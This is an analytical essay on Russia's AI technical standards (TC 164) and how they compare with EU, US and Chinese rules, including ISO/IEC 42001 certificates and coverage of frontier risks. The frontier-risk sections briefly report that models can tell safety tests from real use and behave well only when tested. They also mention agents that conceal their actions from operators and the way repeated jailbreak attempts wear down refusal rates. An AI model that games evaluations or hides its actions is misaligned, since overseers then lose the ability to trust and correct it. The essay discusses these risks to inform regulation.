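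Atabek Atabekov, a legal scholar at RUDN University in Moscow, compared the technical regulation of AI in the US, China, the EU and Russia in *Публично-правовые аспекты технического регулирования искусственного интеллекта в России и мире* (2023). He argued that interested companies build their own competitive advantages into standards, which weakens state control. He objected that the EU's standards bodies are not public authorities and that manufacturers there verify their own products. He also questioned the competence of the companies that drafted two of Russia's AI standards, and found that two GOST R documents define artificial intelligence differently. He wanted a state body to check TC 164's drafts, and only state research institutions to write standards for public bodies.

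His concern about companies has since come up in Brussels, where Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and asked which organisations JTC 21's experts work for. The Commission answered that it had no documents showing this. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

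TC 164 has less of this problem because only organisations can join it, but JTC 21 gives more room to outside interests. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17 partner or liaison organisations, including trade unions and a network of equality bodies, can comment on drafts. TC 164's known drafters are mainly universities and companies. Atabekov's remedy would give the state more control but would not bring in the people AI systems affect.

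Limited access is a weakness of the EU's standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 for sale, although the standard supports a public law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards. That ruling should help anyone who asks the Commission for a cited AI standard. A small company can read the NIST framework without making a request.

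### What a Russian ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

Suppose a Russian company makes software that ranks job applicants and holds a certificate to GOST R ISO/IEC 42001-2024. Rosstandart approved this Russian version of the international standard by Order No. 1549-st of 28 October 2024. The standard describes a management system in which the company sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls and audits itself regularly. The certificate is evidence that the company works this way, but it does not show how accurately or fairly the software ranks applicants.

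In Russia, the certificate may help the company win customers. Advertising its compliance would make the standard binding on the company, but the company would not be presumed to comply with any AI law. The safety duties in the 2026 AI law concern developers of large models, so they would not normally apply to this product.

In the EU, the software would count as high-risk because it affects hiring, and the duties would apply from December 2027. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity. A certificate to the original ISO/IEC 42001 would not give one either, because the European Commission has not cited that standard in the Official Journal. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why it asked for a separate European standard.

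Article 17 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessment. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) finds no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. BSI gains from pointing out such gaps because it sells certification and training, but the Commission agrees with it on this one.

The company could still reuse much of its work, such as its risk records, internal audits and division of responsibilities. It would have to add the compliance strategy, monitoring after sale and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Even if it fully complied with EN 18286, it would still have to meet the Act's product requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Makers of hiring software assess their own conformity under the Act, so they do not need any outside certificate.

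In the United States, no general federal AI law gives the certificate legal effect. It might help in Texas, where the defence extends to other internationally recognised risk frameworks, but the company would first have to persuade a court that a management standard qualifies and that the Russian version is equivalent to the original. NIST's website also has a table matching its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which would help the company answer American customers' questions. For sales outside Russia, the company would probably do better to have its auditor certify it to the international standard, as Yandex did.

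## How far the standards address risks from advanced AI

Most of TC 164's own test methods suit systems that do one job, such as ranking job applicants or reading scans. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, can do a very wide range of tasks, including dangerous ones. Several TC 164 documents would help an organisation that had already decided to look for such dangers, but judging by their scope, none requires a developer to test for a dangerous capability or to hold back a model that has one.

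### The risks in question

The most widely backed list of these risks comes from Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. IISD, a sustainable development institute, summarises the report's three categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Four risks from the first two categories matter most here:

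- **Help with biological or cyber attacks.** In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In cybersecurity competitions, AI agents had reached the top 5%, as Aryamehr Fattahi (2026) notes in a briefing also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
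- **Deception by models.** Fattahi also reports that models have learned to tell safety tests from real use. A model that can do this may behave well only while someone is testing it.
- **Agents acting outside their instructions.** An agent carries out a chain of actions by itself, which makes it harder for people to step in before damage occurs, as heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* explains.
- **Loss of human control.** Here an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

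### What the closest standards ask for

The oldest of the relevant texts, GOST R 59276-2020, covers ways to ensure trust in AI systems. It defines trust as the confidence of users and regulators that a system can perform its assigned functions with the required quality, and it classifies the factors that affect quality over the system's life. This definition works well for a system that reads medical scans. But a chatbot that gave a correct, well-organised answer about how to make a pathogen more infectious would also be performing with high quality, unless its assigned functions included refusing such questions.

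GOST R ISO/IEC 24029-2-2024 covers formal methods for checking the robustness of neural networks. A formal method proves a property for every input in a region, where an ordinary test only samples some of them. Take a scan x that a program classes as healthy, and let ε be the largest change allowed in the brightness of any pixel. The evaluator tries to prove that

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

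If the proof succeeds, no noise of that size can change the diagnosis. This is a stronger guarantee than any test score, but it covers only noise added to the scans the evaluator chose. The bibliography of the series' first part, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022), lists standards for road vehicles, aviation software and clinical trials of medical devices, which suggests who the intended users are.

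The method is hard to apply to a language model because rephrasing a forbidden question is not a small numerical change, and nobody has a formula that separates dangerous answers from harmless ones. Proofs also require a great deal of computation as networks grow, and the 2026 AI law covers models with a billion parameters or more.

GOST R 72514-2026, on impact assessment, comes closest to dealing with misuse. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses an AI system, and it extends the assessment to the system's "foreseeable applications". Its appendices include a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template, according to the Institute of the Information Society. A company that built a chemistry tutor on a language model could record that a user might ask how to make a nerve agent, estimate the harm and decide what to block. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the international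 standard it is based on, organisations also set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The company chooses which tests to run and what level of risk is acceptable.

GOST R 72515-2026 sorts the information people might need about an AI system under four headings: its context, the system as a whole, the model and the data sets. According to the Institute of the Information Society, one of its aims is to provide a basis for later transparency standards for particular technologies. A future standard could therefore use its vocabulary to require developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests. The taxonomy does little about deception by the model itself, because developers can disclose only what they have noticed.

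Two preliminary standards come closer to addressing human control. One of them, *ПНСТ 837-2023* (2023), covers the controllability of AI systems. It relies on an international vocabulary that defines a controllable system as one in which a person or another outside agent can intervene. The standard deals with the transfer of control and its costs, the response to uncertainty during a transfer, and ways to verify that the transfer works. These problems also arise with autopilots and driverless cars, which have no reason to resist. An AI agent that conceals what it is doing poses a different problem, because nothing prompts the operator to take over.

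*ПНСТ 836-2023* (2023), on functional safety, describes three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. The second approach could help with AI agents. An engineer who does not trust the AI controlling a chemical reactor can install a simple pressure valve that the AI cannot override. The same reasoning supports a hard spending limit on a purchasing agent.

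Both documents have drawbacks as a foundation because they are temporary and were drafted from unfinished international texts. ISO and IEC published the final version of the controllability text in 2024. PNST 836 expires on 1 January 2027. PNST 837 dates from November 2023 and can remain in force for only three years, so it will probably expire at about the same time. Unless TC 164 turns them into full standards, Russia will lose the committee's two most relevant texts on human control just as companies begin to deploy agents.

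### Drafts on agents and generative AI

Web searches have found no approved TC 164 standard written specifically for large language models. TC 164 has published the first version of a draft preliminary standard on the general principles of multi-agent systems, according to Nikolai Lobanov's 2026 article *Мандат вместо пароля*, written for the Russian IT publisher Открытые системы. Lobanov points out that Sberbank's corporate architecture department wrote the draft, not its information security staff, and thinks this explains the draft's content. Sberbank develops GigaChat, so it has an interest in how strict the rules are. Other TC 164 members can try to correct for that when the committee reviews the draft.

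The draft is not yet in force, but Lobanov expects buyers to ask about an agent's compliance in tender documents well before any regulator checks it. China already has a national standard for agents, which iXBT.com's *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов* (2026) describes as covering an agent from registration and the issue of credentials through to its calls to outside services.

The most detailed Russian draft on generative AI was written for TC 362, the information protection committee under the security regulator FSTEC, rather than for TC 164. It is a standard on secure AI development by the Institute for System Programming. According to Padaryan and colleagues, the draft covers a model's weights, the guardrails that restrict its behaviour, tools it can call and agents built on it. Developers would have to model threats, protect the training environment, simulate attacks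 and plan for continuous monitoring. The institute has tried the draft on its own work and hoped to have it adopted in 2026, which it acknowledged was optimistic.

This would be a substantial step for security, but it mainly addresses attackers who tamper with the model or steal data from it. A perfectly secure model can still give dangerous help to a paying customer. The institute's testing platform also lags behind the document. By May 2026, it could test models that classify images, video and tables, but support for classifying text was still planned.

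### Measured against the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a convenient benchmark because it turns what is usually expected of frontier developers into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a status that the EU AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter requires signatories to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

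The following comparison is an inference from the scope of the documents, since no published assessment appears to set them side by side.

| Practice | EU code of practice | Nearest TC 164 text |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developers test for the named risks before release and keep assessing them afterwards | GOST R 72514 might lead a company to run such tests, but leaves the choice to it |
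| Limits tied to capability | Developers define risk tiers in advance and do not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable | GOST R 72514 concerns uses and their effects |
| Protection of model weights | Developers set a security goal against outside thieves and insiders | None specific to weights; the TC 362 draft covers them |
| Incident reporting | A first report goes to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | GOST R ISO/IEC 42001-2024 has companies plan how to tell users |
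| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Voluntary certification, normally for a stated use |

The second row matters most. A capability limit commits a developer in advance to act if a model can do something dangerous. For example, the developer may commit not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen unless specified safeguards are in place. It makes this commitment before seeing the test result, when it has less reason to argue against it. An impact assessment starts from what the company plans to do with the system, so a company that plans nothing dangerous may never check what else the model can do.

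### Models without a fixed use

TC 164's method of testing a system for one defined use depends on being able to define that use. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes general-purpose systems as models that perform many tasks rather than just one. An evaluator can sample typical cases for the cancer program, but a general model has no typical cases because its users keep finding new uses for it.

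Misuse makes the problem worse, because an attacker can pick the question most likely to work and try again after a refusal. An average score gives a hospital a rough idea of what to expect from a diagnostic tool, but it provides little information about what a persistent attacker can obtain. If a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests, its score is 99.9%, which would be excellent for a diagnostic tool. But if each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. A script can send that many requests in an afternoon.

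Rosstandart's first standard for AI toys, in force since September 2026, covers talking dolls and robots for children aged 1 to 14. It excludes general-purpose software and digital services, according to St Petersburg Polytechnic University's *Росстандарт утвердил первый ГОСТ для игрушек с технологиями ИИ* (2026). A regulator can reasonably test a doll as a product for children, but the supplier of a general model that answers through the doll would need another standard.

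The argument does not rule out TC 164's method altogether, because an evaluator can specify the hazard instead of the use. The committee's general approach already compares a system with qualified people on the same tasks, and frontier developers do something similar when they compare novices who have a model's help with novices who have only the internet. The main change would be to reverse the pass criterion, so that a model passes if its help makes little difference. A Russian standard for such a test would need a list of hazards, a secret set of tasks and a rule for how hard evaluators must try to draw out the model's full ability. Such a standard would fit the committee's experience better than a broad text on ethics.

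Such tests would cover only the hazards someone had thought to list. They would also face the problem that some models recognise when they are being tested, which does not arise with AI that reads scans.

Impact assessment partly fills the gap. GOST R 72514 covers foreseeable applications, and developers can certainly foresee requests for help with hacking. A conscientious company could therefore use the standard to find most of the misuse risks on Bengio and colleagues' list. But it would have to devise the tests itself, and a careless company could produce an assessment that looks complete without running any tests.

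A better defence of the standards is that SC 42, the international committee whose texts TC 164 adopts, has much the same gap. ISO's catalogue lists its guidance on generative AI risks as a committee draft, and ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2026) was only a preliminary work item in January. The science is also unsettled. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research, so a committee that set a pass mark for it now would largely be guessing.

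The lack of international standards to translate excuses TC 164's gaps on loss of control more than its gaps on biological and cyber misuse, where developers have been running tests for several years. The EU and the United States also faced slow international standards, and in the meantime the EU used its code of practice and the United States used NIST's generative AI profile. Rosstandart also bases its claim to leadership on original test methods, so it can't easily argue that it had nothing to translate.

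### Russia's distance from the frontier

A more practical reply is that Russia hardly needs frontier rules because its developers are not at the frontier. The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls projects such as GigaChat niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He attributes this lag to weak property rights and concentrated political power, and says the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have made it worse. His commentary compares economies and institutions and does not test any models, but few observers would put a Russian model among the world's strongest.

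If that is right, it is somewhat unfair to measure TC 164 against the EU commitments in the table, because a European developer whose models fell below the systemic-risk threshold would not have to meet any of them either.

But the reply applies only to models that Russians train from scratch. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, modify and run. Russian companies already build on these models. T-Bank's technology arm, for example, based its T-pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's Qwen3. A country can therefore be years behind in training models while its companies and criminals run models that are much closer to the best available.

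The 2026 AI law does little about this. It lets "national" models build on foreign open-licence ones, but its safety duties fall on the model's developer. Lobanov points out that a company that builds an agent for its own processes from a finished model has none of those duties. The duties start only on 1 March 2027. From the same date, the government may require certain sectors to use only sovereign or national models, though Lobanov reads the law as letting systems launched earlier follow the old rules until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia. *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru, 2026), which described the bill in June, reports that liability and cross-border models were left to later acts.

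Exposure to failures of corporate AI agents may be modest for now. A survey of 50 of Russia's largest organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 found that only 7–10% of projects involving language models, chatbots and agents had reached full industrial use, according to www1.ru (2026). This doesn't indicate how likely misuse is, since someone planning a cyber attack doesn't depend on corporate AI projects.

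Open weights also change which safeguards are worth standardising. A Russian rule on guarding weights does not protect a model that anyone can download, and a GOST will not stop a criminal from misusing one at home. The useful safeguards are those a deployer can apply: limits on what an agent may access, logs of its actions, a working way to stop it, and incident reports. A TC 164 standard could specify all of these without waiting for Russia to develop frontier models, and the multi-agent draft is an obvious place to start.

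### What other Russian instruments add

Russia's 2021 AI ethics code is the instrument that most directly addresses the most extreme risk. Buryaga and colleagues describe a provision on promptly identifying AI that has developed into a "strong" system, roughly one with general abilities like a human's. The provision appears under a heading on controlling recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself more capable. It encourages developers to collaborate on verifying information about how such systems might arise and on preventing the threats they carry, and it calls for state control over their use. Under another principle, people are responsible for what AI does, and moral choices are not left to AI.

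Few standards state the concern so plainly, but the code contains no test for deciding when a system has become "strong", no contact to notify and no required action afterwards. By April 2025, 335 businesses and 21 public bodies in Russia had joined it. Compliance is voluntary, though a commission monitors how the code works, and Buryaga and colleagues note that the state could make joining a condition of support. TC 164 could supply the missing test by defining measurable signs of strong AI, such as the length of task a system can complete unaided or its success at improving its own training code.

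Other documents address narrower areas. A separate declaration with Russian signatories covers responsible generative AI, and the Bank of Russia's draft *Методические рекомендации* (2026) deals with the information security of AI in finance. Neither is binding, unlike FSTEC's rules for state systems.

The large tests that Russian institutions have built for language models often focus on politics. Padaryan and colleagues present SLAVA, a set of about 14,000 tasks on history, social studies, political science and geography. It grades questions by how provocative they are and draws on sources close to the Russian state's position. A related system, GRACE-LLM, rephrases test questions in more than ten ways and can run them on over 50 models. Much of this tooling would work equally well with questions about pathogens or software exploits, so Russia seems to lack dangerous-capability testing less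 because the engineering is missing than because nobody has a duty to ask for it.
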